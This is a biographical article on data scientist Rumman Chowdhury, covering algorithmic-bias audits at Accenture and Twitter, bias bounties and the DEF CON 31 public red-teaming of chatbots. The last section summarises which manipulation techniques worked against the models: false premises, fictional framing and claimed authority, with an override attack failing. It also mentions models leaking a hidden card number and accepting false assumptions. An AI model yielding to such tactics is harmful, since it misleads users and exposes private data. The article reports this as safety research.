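# Rumman Chowdhury: a career in responsible AI

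## Education, Accenture and Parity, to early 2021

Rumman Chowdhury (born 1980) is an American data scientist with a doctorate in political science. She led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture and then at Twitter, co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and became the first US Science Envoy for AI. Few people have tried to check AI systems for harm from so many positions, and her career shows what such checks can find and where they fall short.

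Responsible AI is the practice of finding and reducing the harms that an organisation's AI systems do to people. One such harm is algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people. A hiring program is biased, for example, if it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an automated system against stated criteria. Insiders or outsiders can carry one out, though the outsiders often work for the company whose system they examine. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues distinguish these second-party assessments from true third-party audits and regard second-party assessments as the main means of studying what AI systems do to society.

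### Studies and first jobs

Chowdhury earned a degree in management science and political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003 and one in statistics and quantitative methods from Columbia University in 2006. She was already working in Silicon Valley when she completed her doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2017.

In her dissertation, *Beating Plowshares into Swords: The Impact of the Metropolitan-Military Complex* (2017), Chowdhury asked whether local democracy suffers when the military dominates a region's economy. She gathered data on 361 American metropolitan areas at three points between 1990 and 2006. She divided military income into personnel (the pay of people on bases) and procurement (contracts with companies such as Boeing). She compared both with local public spending and an index of social capital, which combines membership of clubs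 and associations, voter turnout, census response and the number of nonprofits.

She first ran a regression that controlled for fixed differences between areas and between years. For every extra $1,000 per head in military personnel income, public spending fell by $1,194 per head. Procurement had no clear effect. Social capital also fell, but only by about 0.003 on a scale running roughly from −3.3 to 2. She then used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees (500 in this case), to see whether past military income helped to predict later spending. She replaced each variable with random noise and measured how much worse the predictions became. Replacing the 1990 personnel figures raised the error in predicting 2006 spending by 4.3 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for procurement. The method ranks variables by how useful they are for prediction but does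 not show the direction of an effect.

These findings did not explain why spending was lower. The military might attract residents who want small government, in which case democracy is working, or the dominant industry might get its way against residents' wishes. To separate the two explanations, Chowdhury used the base closures that followed the Cold War as a natural experiment, since a federal commission decided them and local politicians had little say. She compared answers to a national survey from 1990 and 1996. Where military income rose, more residents felt that the average citizen had no say in government, but their interest in politics and their support for spending on health and schools stayed the same. She concluded that this was political capture, and supported the statistics with a comparison of two cities. Las Vegas, where the casinos wanted visitors, expanded its airport, while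 San Diego could not move its airport onto land that the military valued.

That conclusion depends most on the survey step, which is also the least direct. The survey sampled about 1,500 people a year across the country, far too few to measure opinion in any one city. Chowdhury therefore modelled local opinion by estimating how opinion varied with demographic traits and weighting the estimates by each area's population.

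Little is recorded about Rumman Chowdhury's early jobs. Her website says she began her career at the Council of State Governments, an organisation that serves US state governments, and in market forecasting for a consulting firm, but gives no dates. She later taught data science at the Metis boot camp and worked at the company Quotient, both before 2017. In a 2018 interview with Joshua New, *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, she said she got her first data science job by arguing that a quantitative social scientist could both calculate a result and explain what it meant in context. She said the only thing she still had to learn was how to write code that would run at scale.

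### Accenture

Accenture hired her in January 2017 for a new post. The firm expected AI to affect all of its business. She told New that it wanted someone who understood the technology as a data scientist and could judge, as a social scientist, how people and institutions would react to it. She spent the first year mostly raising awareness. After that, her job was to build products and turn them into a business.

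She preferred "responsible" to "ethical" in her title because she did not think it her place to tell clients what was moral. She thought broad principles such as "AI should do no harm" were useless until someone specified what counted as harm, and to whom. So she began with the values a client had already adopted. One bank, for example, worried about AI's effect on jobs because of its code of business ethics, although no regulator had asked it to consider this. This was a practical way to start working with a company, but it also made the standard depend on the values the client already professed.

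The BBC included Chowdhury in its 100 Women of 2017, and in 2018 Forbes named her one of five people shaping AI. In these years she also coined "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming technology for decisions that people made.

### The Fairness Tool

Her best-known product at Accenture began with a five-day workshop in April 2018 at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Accenture set the problem, and a team of mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers reviewed the literature and built a prototype. The institute's *Data Study Group Final Report* describes their work and lists a manager from Accenture's UK responsible AI practice as a team member, but not Chowdhury. According to Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* (2018), she developed the tool with the group's help, and she presented it in London that June.

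Chowdhury's website describes Accenture's product as the first enterprise tool for detecting and reducing bias. The word "enterprise" matters to that claim because the product was for clients. Axios reported that Facebook had already talked publicly about its Fairness Flow tool, and that the recruiting start-up Pymetrics was releasing the code of a tool it had built to check its own algorithms.

The tool worked on classification models, which sort people into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". *Auditing algorithms for bias* (Chowdhury and Mulani, 2018) describes three steps.

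The first looks for proxies. A user names the sensitive variables, such as race, gender or age, and the tool measures how closely each is connected with the rest of the data. Deleting race from a lending model does little good if the postcode stays in and people of different races live in different places, an example that Insurance Journal (2018) gave in its report of the launch. The measure of connection is mutual information:

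MI(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of applicants who have both values, such as a given postcode and a given race, and p(x) p(y) is the share expected if the two variables were unrelated. When they are unrelated, the fraction equals one, so its logarithm and the total are both zero. The more strongly the variables are related, the higher the total. The Turing researchers rescaled it to run from zero to one. They also sorted continuous variables such as age into at most five bands, because the measure in this form needs separate categories. That probably explains the warning in Axios that the tool could not handle continuous variables.

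Mutual information only measures the connection between variables, and removing that connection takes a separate step. Insurance Journal was wrong to write that mutual information "essentially eliminates the bias". In the prototype, the researchers altered the other variables so that an applicant's gender was harder to infer from them. They advised trying several degrees of this "repair", since a complete one can badly damage accuracy.

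In the second step, the tool compares the model's errors across groups. A model can look accurate overall even if most of its errors affect one small group. Chowdhury and Mulani say the tool then applies a "statistical distortion" to make the errors more similar across groups, and that the user decides how much distortion to apply.

The third step deals with false positives, cases where the model answers "yes" but should have answered "no". The user picks a false positive rate, and the tool applies it to every group. In the prototype, the researchers did this by giving each group its own cutoff score.

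In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay and 200 would default; in group B, 600 would repay and 400 would default. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The last column uses the cost weights that came with the Turing team's data: five units for each bad loan and one for each good customer turned away.

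| Rule | Group A loans: repaid / defaulted | Group B loans: repaid / defaulted | False positive rate, A / B | Correct decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all | 720 / 60 | 480 / 60 | 30% / 15% | 84% | 800 |
| Stricter cutoff for A | 640 / 30 | 480 / 60 | 15% / 15% | 81.5% | 730 |
| Looser cutoff for B | 720 / 60 | 540 / 120 | 30% / 30% | 84% | 1,040 |

With a single cutoff, group A gets the benefit of the doubt twice as often. The bank can equalise the rates by being stricter with A, but this lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and helps nobody in group B. The bank refuses another 110 people in group A, 80 of whom would have repaid. If it is more lenient with B instead, accuracy stays the same, but the number of bad loans rises from 120 to 180 and the cost goes up by 30 percent. Both rules satisfy the same definition of fairness but have quite different consequences, and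 the bank cannot use arithmetic to decide which it should prefer. Chowdhury and Mulani accepted this openly. Their tool displayed the change in accuracy and left the trade-off to the user.

Chowdhury told Insurance Journal that there is often, but not always, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In her London demonstration, on German credit data, fairer error rates made the model more accurate. The evidence is slight. She apparently used the same data set as the Turing researchers, which covers only 1,000 applicants and records whether the lender approved them, not whether they repaid. "Accuracy" on such data means agreement with a past lender's judgement. If that lender was prejudiced, a model can have equal error rates and still reproduce the prejudice.

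There is a further complication in the choice of definition. Chowdhury called her standard "predictive parity" and chose it, she told New, because it had legal precedent and companies could act on it. What she described was equal false positive rates. The Turing researchers used "predictive parity" for something else, namely that a "yes" should be equally reliable in every group, and the two usually conflict. They cited a formula by Alexandra Chouldechova:

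FPR = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the share of the group who would repay, PPV the share of approved applicants who do repay, and FNR the share of good applicants whom the model rejects. If p differs between two groups, the other three quantities cannot all be the same for both groups. In the second row of the table, both groups have a false positive rate of 15 percent, and the model rejects 20 percent of good applicants in each. But 96 percent of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 89 percent in group B.

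The same conflict lay behind the most famous dispute in the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that an algorithm used in American bail decisions wrongly labelled black prisoners as high-risk at twice the rate of white prisoners. The algorithm met the other standard, since its scores were equally reliable for both groups.

### What the tool left out

A deeper objection is that people can apply a statistical correction without questioning the system itself. They can make a lending model's mistakes more even, for example, without asking whether a model should decide on loans at all. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders argue in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that auditing tools concerned only with a model's outputs may end up validating unfair systems. The Turing researchers made part of this point about their own prototype. They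 wrote that some unfairness needs human intervention or a different way of gathering data, and that they had not had time to examine who is responsible when an algorithm discriminates.

New asked Chowdhury about harms that are neither obvious nor illegal. She gave the example of image searches for "CEO", which return mostly white men. The results accurately reflect who runs companies, but they may also shape children's ideas of who can run one. She saw no right answer for an engineer to code. She said the tool was meant partly to start conversations, so that data scientists could take such questions to superiors with the authority to give them direction. She also disliked how some clients saw the tool. "People seem to want a push-button solution that will somehow magically solve fairness," she told Insurance Journal.

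This is a reasonable answer to the question of who should define fairness, but only a partial answer to the larger question. A manager who sees the trade-off on a screen may well decide to scrap the model, but nothing in the three steps prompts anyone to consider doing so. Accenture later advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that numbers need to be combined with qualitative judgement, because fairness has no single definition.

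Chowdhury told New that she drew on her training almost every day. She named the statistics from her master's degree and, for the Fairness Tool in particular, the political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose the rules of society without knowing what place they would have in it. She did not mention the methods of her dissertation, though it involved a related problem. Race and income were so closely correlated in her metropolitan data that ordinary regression had trouble separating them, and the same kind of correlation makes a postcode stand in for race.

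Accenture later piloted the tool with Allied Irish Banks. Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a one-page summary of the project, has no figures on whether any lending decision changed.

### Parity

Much of what Chowdhury and her team did at Accenture was interpret between a client's data scientists, lawyers and executives, who each described the same model in their own terms. Auditing a single model could take months, according to MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics? These Startups Are Here to Help* (2021). In November 2020 she left to found Parity, a start-up intended to do this work with software.

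The product first helped a client decide the purpose of an audit, such as finding bias or proving legal compliance, and then recommended ways to deal with the problem. Chowdhury hoped to cut the work to a few weeks, a goal MIT Technology Review reported when the company was only about two months old.

Parity described the problem more fully in later comments to NIST. It wrote that large companies kept information about their models on separate platforms, so reviews before a model's approval were inconsistent and developers could not find what they needed to reduce the risks. Parity was selling audits before any law required them, yet it acknowledged that big firms rarely reduce a risk unless somebody requires them to, and that some data scientists and executives did not think discrimination was urgent.

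About two months after Parity was founded, Twitter hired Chowdhury's team, and in February 2021 she became a director there. She told Tech Brew in *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) that Parity had been doing well and that she had not been looking for a job. She made up her mind when her lead investor asked what she wanted to have done in five years' time. She wanted to steer a young field in the right direction, and she thought few companies affected the public as much as Twitter. She judged the offer partly by research she had published in her last months at Accenture on what responsible AI teams need, above all access to senior leaders, measures of success beyond revenue, and a company that responds well when something goes wrong.

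Parity re-incorporated under new leaders. Liz O'Sullivan was its chief executive by late 2022, and that November it finished auditing the hiring software of Beamery, a recruitment company. Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias* calls this a third-party audit, although Beamery had approached Parity for it and the two firms had become partners.

The method now differed considerably from the Fairness Tool. O'Sullivan first asked whether AI could do the job at all and whether it suited the purpose. Some prospective clients, she said, had made all the right measurements on systems that should not have used AI. Her auditors next interviewed the people who built and ran the system and those it affected, partly to learn how recruiters used its recommendations. They then checked each of the model's features for unexpected links with protected groups, much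 as Accenture's tool had done. O'Sullivan argued that averages over very large numbers can hide harm to a few people, and that companies have to repeat audits because each one is a snapshot. She also understood why companies hesitated, since an audit that uncovers a problem can add to their legal liability.

O'Sullivan has since founded another company, Vera. Chowdhury used the Parity name again for two later ventures. *Dr. Rumman Chowdhury*, a profile by the American think tank CNAS, lists them as Parity Consulting and the Parity Responsible Innovation Fund.

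## Auditing Twitter's algorithms, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021, Chowdhury became director of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META (unrelated to the company Meta), which she ran until November 2022. She had worked on clients' models at Accenture and Parity, but at Twitter she examined her own employer's algorithms. Twitter, now X, has since changed the systems the team studied, so the results describe the platform as it was then.

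### The team and its powers

Twitter said in April 2021 that META's engineers, researchers and data scientists would look for unintended harm in the company's algorithms and help decide which problems to tackle first. They also led a wider working group with members from the product, research, and trust and safety teams. Jutta Williams, who joined during the same period as Chowdhury, led META's product work. Rappler's list of the first planned analyses included Twitter's image-cropping algorithm and the fairness of home timeline recommendations.

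The team could study a system, propose changes and publish what it found. Twitter said the findings might lead it to remove an algorithm or set new standards, but would not always produce visible changes. Twitter did not say the team could block a product. Outside ethicists were still cautiously optimistic. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her that February, praised the initiative's approach, according to The Next Web.

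### The image-cropping audit

From January 2018, Twitter cropped pictures for its previews with a saliency model, software that predicts where people will look first. The model scored every point on a grid, based on patterns learned from three public sets of eye-tracking data. A second program then trimmed the picture's width or height to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the scores were nearly symmetrical from left to right, the program kept the centre.

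In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's image previews favoured his own white face over that of a Black colleague. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) recounts that thousands of people shared such examples and many ran their own tests. Twitter had tested the model before launch. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explained that the company had put two faces in one picture, recorded which face held the highest score, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter found no bias, but in 200 trials with an even split, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed gaps of the size that a later one found.

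Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) carried out that later test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They took photographs of celebrities from the public database Wikidata and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they repeated the same test 10,000 times, drawing one picture at random from each group, placing them side by side and running the model. Their standard was demographic parity, meaning each group should have the highest score half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as differences from 50 percent, which correspond to the following shares.

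| Comparison | Group with the advantage | Share of pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| Black and white people | White people | 54% |
| Black and white women | White women | 57% |
| Black and white men | White men | 52% |

When the researchers paired photographs of white women with photographs of Black men, the algorithm favored the white woman in 63.5 percent of pairs. The margin of error was one percentage point either way, but it accounts only for the random choice of pairs. The collection had only 213 photographs of white women, so each appeared in dozens of pairs, and its celebrity portraits may not resemble the pictures that most people post. The audit established a bias in this collection but could not measure its exact size on Twitter.

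Its cause was also uncertain. When the researchers scored each picture separately, the gap between women and men remained, but the racial gap reversed among men and shrank among women, so the surroundings affected the racial gap. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin may have stood out more. Yee and colleagues considered this explanation plausible but unproven, and did not think it excused the result.

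The researchers were more certain about a flaw in the cropping rule, which they called "argmax bias". If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, the first appears in every preview, not in 51 percent of them. Everyone who posts the picture gets the same crop, so a tiny difference in scores can hide one person across the whole platform.

Users had also complained that the previews cut off women's heads and showed their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of each sex and found that no more than three per sex were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested pictures where the error was most likely, using 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events in front of backdrops full of logos. Twitter's system produced what they called "male-gaze-like"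 crops in 138 of them, or 41 percent, and in one album the rate reached 79 percent. The highest saliency score had often fallen on a logo. Google's and Apple's models kept the face in view in almost every case.

The outside researchers chose pictures likely to cause the problem, so the 41 percent figure does not apply to ordinary photographs. But Twitter's own sample was too small and too general to reveal that its system failed that often in some common situations.

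Yee and colleagues doubted that equal numbers would have settled the matter, because they thought the meaning of a crop depends on context. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two people means something different in a picture of software engineers than in a picture of criminals, they argued, and the model cannot distinguish between them. They considered several repairs, such as averaging the highest scores or letting users pick from a few suggested points, but thought it best to show the whole picture where possible. Twitter began testing this in March 2021 and introduced it for everyone on its phone apps in May, along with an accurate preview for the person posting. "How to crop an image is a decision best made by people," the company wrote. Accenture's Fairness Tool, by contrast, had offered its users ways to adjust a model.

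Chowdhury's part in this audit was small. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to META and Mishra to another research team, and they had started before she arrived. The paper's acknowledgements list her as a reviewer. The audit was also only partly responsible for the change. Public complaints had already led Twitter to promise in October 2020, before it had the new results, that it would rely less on automatic cropping. The audit provided the evidence and the argument that a fairer model would not be enough.

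### The first bias bounty

The next project, a bias bounty, was largely Chowdhury's. Software companies have long run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bias bounty is a contest that pays outsiders for finding and documenting bias in an AI system. Researchers had proposed the idea in a 2020 paper, according to Tech Monitor. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she thought of her version at the hacker conference DEF CON about three years before the contest. She had also noticed that the people who exposed the cropping problem had done useful work for Twitter without pay.

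Chowdhury first had to persuade the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and then met the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, with Williams. Williams dealt with the legal, security, marketing and budget departments, and mentioning Agrawal's support helped. The cropping code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets. The team had about four weeks to prepare.

Twitter opened the contest on July 30, 2021, and closed it on August 6 (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, could enter. Contestants received the saliency model and the cropping code, and had to design their own assessment of a possible harm, using both numbers and qualitative argument. There were eight entries by the last evening and about four times as many by the next morning. META had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before four judges from AI and security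 made the final decision. One of the judges, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security.

Scoring was the hardest part. A security flaw either lets an intruder in or does not, whereas people disagree about what is harmful. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the rubric took account of the type of harm, the damage and the number of users affected. One contestant showed how it worked in practice. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested photographs of homes and possessions from poor and rich households around the world. The model tended to favour the rooms of the poor, perhaps because they were more cluttered, and the possessions of the rich. Verő then graded the entry as follows:

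- Base points for the harms: stereotyping 20, erasure 15, under-representation 20 and damage to reputation 8, a total of 63.
- Multipliers: damage 1.2, affected users 1.3, likelihood 1.3, justification 1.0 and clarity 1.5, a total of 6.3.
- Score: 63 × 6.3 = 396.9.

This was Verő's own estimate, not the judges' score, but it helps in assessing a criticism of the rubric by Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. Costanza-Chock praised the extra points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community, but objected to rewarding harms that affect more people. Small groups, such as trans people, may suffer the worst harms, and contestants would have less reason to study them. The objection is sound in principle, but the penalty was modest in Verő's calculation. Lowering the factor for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would reduce the score by 18.9 points, or about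 5 percent.

Twitter paid $7,000 in prizes: $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the first three places, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries. The first prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL in Switzerland. He used a computer model to generate realistic faces with different features and compared their saliency scores. According to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he found that faces scored higher if they looked slim, young and stereotypically feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm colour. The internal audit had sorted people only by race and gender, so it could not have found the effects of age and weight.

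Other contestants looked beyond the original question. The runners-up, HALT AI, found that the system sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, in third place, showed that it favoured Latin over Arabic script, and Vincenzo di Cicco found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. Yee had admitted that the team's own paper was limited in scope, and in a week the contestants produced a much longer list of possible harms.

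The harms were possible but had not been firmly measured. Kulynych said there had not been enough time for rigour and that his entry had many limitations. He still thought early warnings were worth having, because harmful software might otherwise stay in use for years before anyone had full proof. He was more worried about harms that a bounty cannot catch. If a company designs an algorithm to spread clickbait because this keeps people on the site, the harm comes from the design and there is no bug to report.

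The contest also posed little risk to Twitter's business, because the company had already stopped using the algorithm on most pictures on phones, though it could still bring bad publicity. Chowdhury hoped for a permanent rewards programme, which she acknowledged would need a lot of investment, but Twitter's rules described the contest as a "one-off". In a report that drew on security bounties, the Algorithmic Justice League concluded that such schemes are of little use unless the organisation has people and procedures to act on the reports, and that the companies that pay for them usually keep the right to prevent publication. Later projects such as Bias Buccaneers used the format outside Twitter.

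### Which politicians the timeline amplified

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the ranking algorithm for the home timeline, the core of the product, favoured one side in politics. This question was of much greater public interest than cropping. The study was possible because Twitter kept a random 1 percent of accounts on the old feed when it introduced personalised timelines in 2016. The old feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, with the newest first. The researchers compared this control group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4 percent that had the personalised feed. Chowdhury ran META when the study came out but was not one of its six authors.

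They measured how many people in each group saw at least one post from a politician or party. A post counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio is then:

amplification = (share of personalised group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached − 1) × 100%

Suppose a country has 100,000 users with the chronological feed and 400,000 with the personalised one, and a party's posts reach 10,000 of the first group and 80,000 of the second. The shares are 10 and 20 percent, so a user with the personalised feed is twice as likely to see the party's posts, which is an amplification of 100 percent. Amplification of zero means both groups are equally likely to see them.

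The researchers studied 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, Twitter's algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its rival on the left. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada (43 percent amplification for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives). Being in government did not explain the gap, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

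All parties gained some reach from the personalised feed, partly because it could include posts from accounts that a user did not follow, such as those a friend had liked. The chronological feed could include such posts only if someone the user followed had shared them.

The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. A party's amplification can differ from that of its members because their audiences overlap. Imagine a party with two politicians, each of whom reaches 100 of every 1,000 users on the chronological feed and 200 on the personalised one. Each has an amplification of 100 percent. On the chronological feed they reach different people, 200 in total. If the personalised feed shows both of them to mostly the same people, their combined audience might be only 250, making the party's amplification 25 percent. If their audiences stay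 separate, the total is 400 and the party's amplification is 100 percent. The findings therefore do not show that the algorithm gave any given right-wing politician an advantage.

The results for American news were weaker. The researchers examined about 100 million posts linking to articles and classified the outlets using two independent ratings of media bias. On one rating, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and those on the right gained slightly more than those on the left. On the other, partisan left outlets gained least, at 10.5 percent, and most of the rest differed little.

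Huszár and colleagues could not explain why this happened. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would like, share or reply to them, so the cause might lie in what politicians posted, in how their followers behaved or in the model itself. They mentioned the parties' different strategies on Twitter as one possibility. The experiment probably underestimated the effect, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the personalised feed and shared. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the feed under study kept changing.

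Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* credited the company with providing evidence for criticism that had been speculative for years. Among those critics were conservatives, who had long accused Twitter of suppressing them, but the study did not support that charge as far as ranking was concerned. It could not show whether moderators treated one side more harshly, because removed posts and warnings affected both groups of users alike. The study also did not support the fear that algorithms promote extremists. By one rating, partisan news outlets had gained more than centrist ones, but Huszár and colleagues pointed out that an outlet can consistently favour one party without being extreme.

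### The end of the team

META then began researching political bias, work that Chowdhury thought might have helped Twitter avoid penalising some viewpoints unfairly. The Quint reported that the company shelved the team's work while Elon Musk's purchase was pending. Musk completed the purchase in late October 2022, and within about a week the company began laying off thousands of employees. On November 4, Chowdhury posted a picture that appeared to show her locked out of her work email, and Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen colleagues who had lost their jobs. Joan Deitchman, a senior manager, confirmed that the company had cut the whole team. Fortune (2023) dated the cut to some days before the mass layoffs, but these posts and VentureBeat's report at the time indicate that it was part of them.

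Chowdhury believed that politics was part of the reason. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), the Harvard institute where she was then a fellow, published her complaint that people mistook scientific work on ethics for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Money is an equally plausible reason. Fortune described ethics teams as among the first targets when technology companies cut costs that year, although Microsoft, Meta and Google insisted that ethics remained central to their work.

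Whatever the motive, the team had no protection. Executives had allowed it to see internal data, publish embarrassing results and invite outsiders to find more, and new owners could withdraw that permission at once. A company is hardly accountable to auditors it can dismiss in the middle of an inquiry. The finished work survived because META had published it, and Verő and Prabhu's team both built on the cropping code. The research on political bias ended, and nobody remained on the team to explain the pattern that Huszár and colleagues had found or to check whether it persisted.

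Outsiders have since examined X without the company's help, but with less information. Amnesty International (2025) analysed the recommendation code that X had made public and concluded that its design had played a central role in spreading false stories after a 2024 attack in Southport, England, that was followed by racist riots. Published code can show what a system rewards, but not how much the ranking changes what people see, which Twitter had measured by comparing two random groups of users.

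## Humane Intelligence and public testing of AI, 2022 to 2025

Chowdhury began taking the bias bounty outside Twitter before the company laid her off. On October 20, 2022, two weeks before the layoffs, a new nonprofit called Bias Buccaneers opened its first contest at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, a January 2023 account of the project, names Chowdhury and Jutta Williams as founders. Orange's *The bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias* names two more founders, Subho Majumdar, who managed AI projects at a Seattle technology company, and Ben Colman, who ran the deepfake-detection start-up Reality Defender.

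Contestants built models to analyse pictures of faces for bias and could win up to $6,000. Microsoft, Twitter and NIST were among the organisations that helped with planning. The founders funded the programme themselves, apart from some seed money for the first contest. They wanted to run bounties continuously, which they considered very different from holding one successful event.

Sources disagree about when Humane Intelligence began because the organisation changed its name in stages. According to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*, it launched as Bias Buccaneers in 2022, used the name Humane Intelligence from 2023 and adopted it officially in 2024. Williams was its chief operating officer by December 2023, as SCAI's *Jutta Williams* (2023) records. By then the nonprofit had begun red teaming, including an exercise on scientific misinformation with Britain's Royal Society.

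### Red teaming by the public

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. In cybersecurity, a company typically hires hackers to attack its system privately before release so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. AI companies have adopted the practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text using patterns learned from vast amounts of writing. Testers mostly attack these models with ordinary language instead of code. They look for failures such as false statements or prejudiced answers, though people can disagree about whether a particular answer is a failure.

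The organisers whom Iyengar interviewed for *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) thought the public could help with this. They said a crowd has more varied experience than a small team chosen by a company and gives a more realistic picture of how people might cause harm by accident. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at the AI company Anthropic, said in CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that a company could not do red teaming at scale on its own.

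### The challenge at DEF CON 31

Humane Intelligence tried this at DEF CON in August 2023 with AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and SeedAI, a nonprofit that flew in 220 students from 18 states. The White House backed the event, and CyberScoop reported that the AI companies agreed to take part only after it became involved. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight companies whose models the public tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also participated, which is probably why some reports count nine. Scale AI built the testing platform.

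Participants chose from 21 tasks, which the organisers had matched to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In some tasks, participants tried to elicit false information about law, politics, economics or geography. Others concerned prejudice, private data, bad security advice, or a model claiming to be a human or a licensed professional. The organisers hid the models' names. Participants submitted conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and earned points for those the judges accepted. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

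The judges sometimes disagreed, for example over a response stating that doctors had more value than people in other professions. The task was to make a model rank one group of people above another, and some judges thought the response described only the value of the work. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought it counted because who gets to become a doctor is not random. She told CyberScoop that drawing such lines is an ideological choice, which makes it hard to build technical systems to enforce them.

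Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them, of which the judges accepted 2,702. These totals come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39 percent, but the totals work out at 42.3 percent. The table combines the slides' conversation counts with success rates from the transparency report of April 2024, as reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*.

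| Type of failure sought | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Disclosure of a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Unauthorised access to a fictitious company's network | 1,378 | More than half |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment from overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
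| Claims that some people are worth less than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These success rates measure the share of submitted conversations that the judges accepted, not how often the models failed. In mathematics, the judges accepted 76 percent of the conversations that participants chose to submit. Across all tasks, participants submitted only 37 percent of their conversations, so the judges accepted about 15 percent of all conversations. That isn't a failure rate either, since some participants may have given up or run out of time. ITPro Today reported 2,702 as the number of submissions, but that was the number accepted.

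Participants' choice of tasks also affected what the event could find. The credit card and mathematics tasks accounted for 23 percent of conversations. The two tasks on demographic prejudice and the one on overcorrection together accounted for less than 10 percent, although bias was a main reason for inviting a varied public. A task on differences between languages drew 414 conversations, or about 2 percent.

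Well-known tricks generally failed against the models. One familiar attack, meant to cancel a model's earlier instructions, failed all 580 times. Participants did better when they built a false assumption into a question, because the models often answered as if it were true and added more falsehoods. Framing a request as fiction or claiming to be an authority on a subject also worked. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

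This is the most useful finding of the exercise, because people make false assumptions in ordinary conversation without meaning to attack anything. But the participants were trying to make the models fail, so the results cannot show how often it happens by accident. The researchers also found that when users wrote aggressively, the models did not push them to further extremes, unlike social media algorithms. The models mostly matched the user's tone, which can still reinforce a harmful view, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

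Chowdhury wrote the transparency report with four co-authors. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary and main limitations. The data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra filters, so a pooled success rate combines results from very different products. The exercise covered only text, and Chowdhury and her co-authors called their analysis preliminary.

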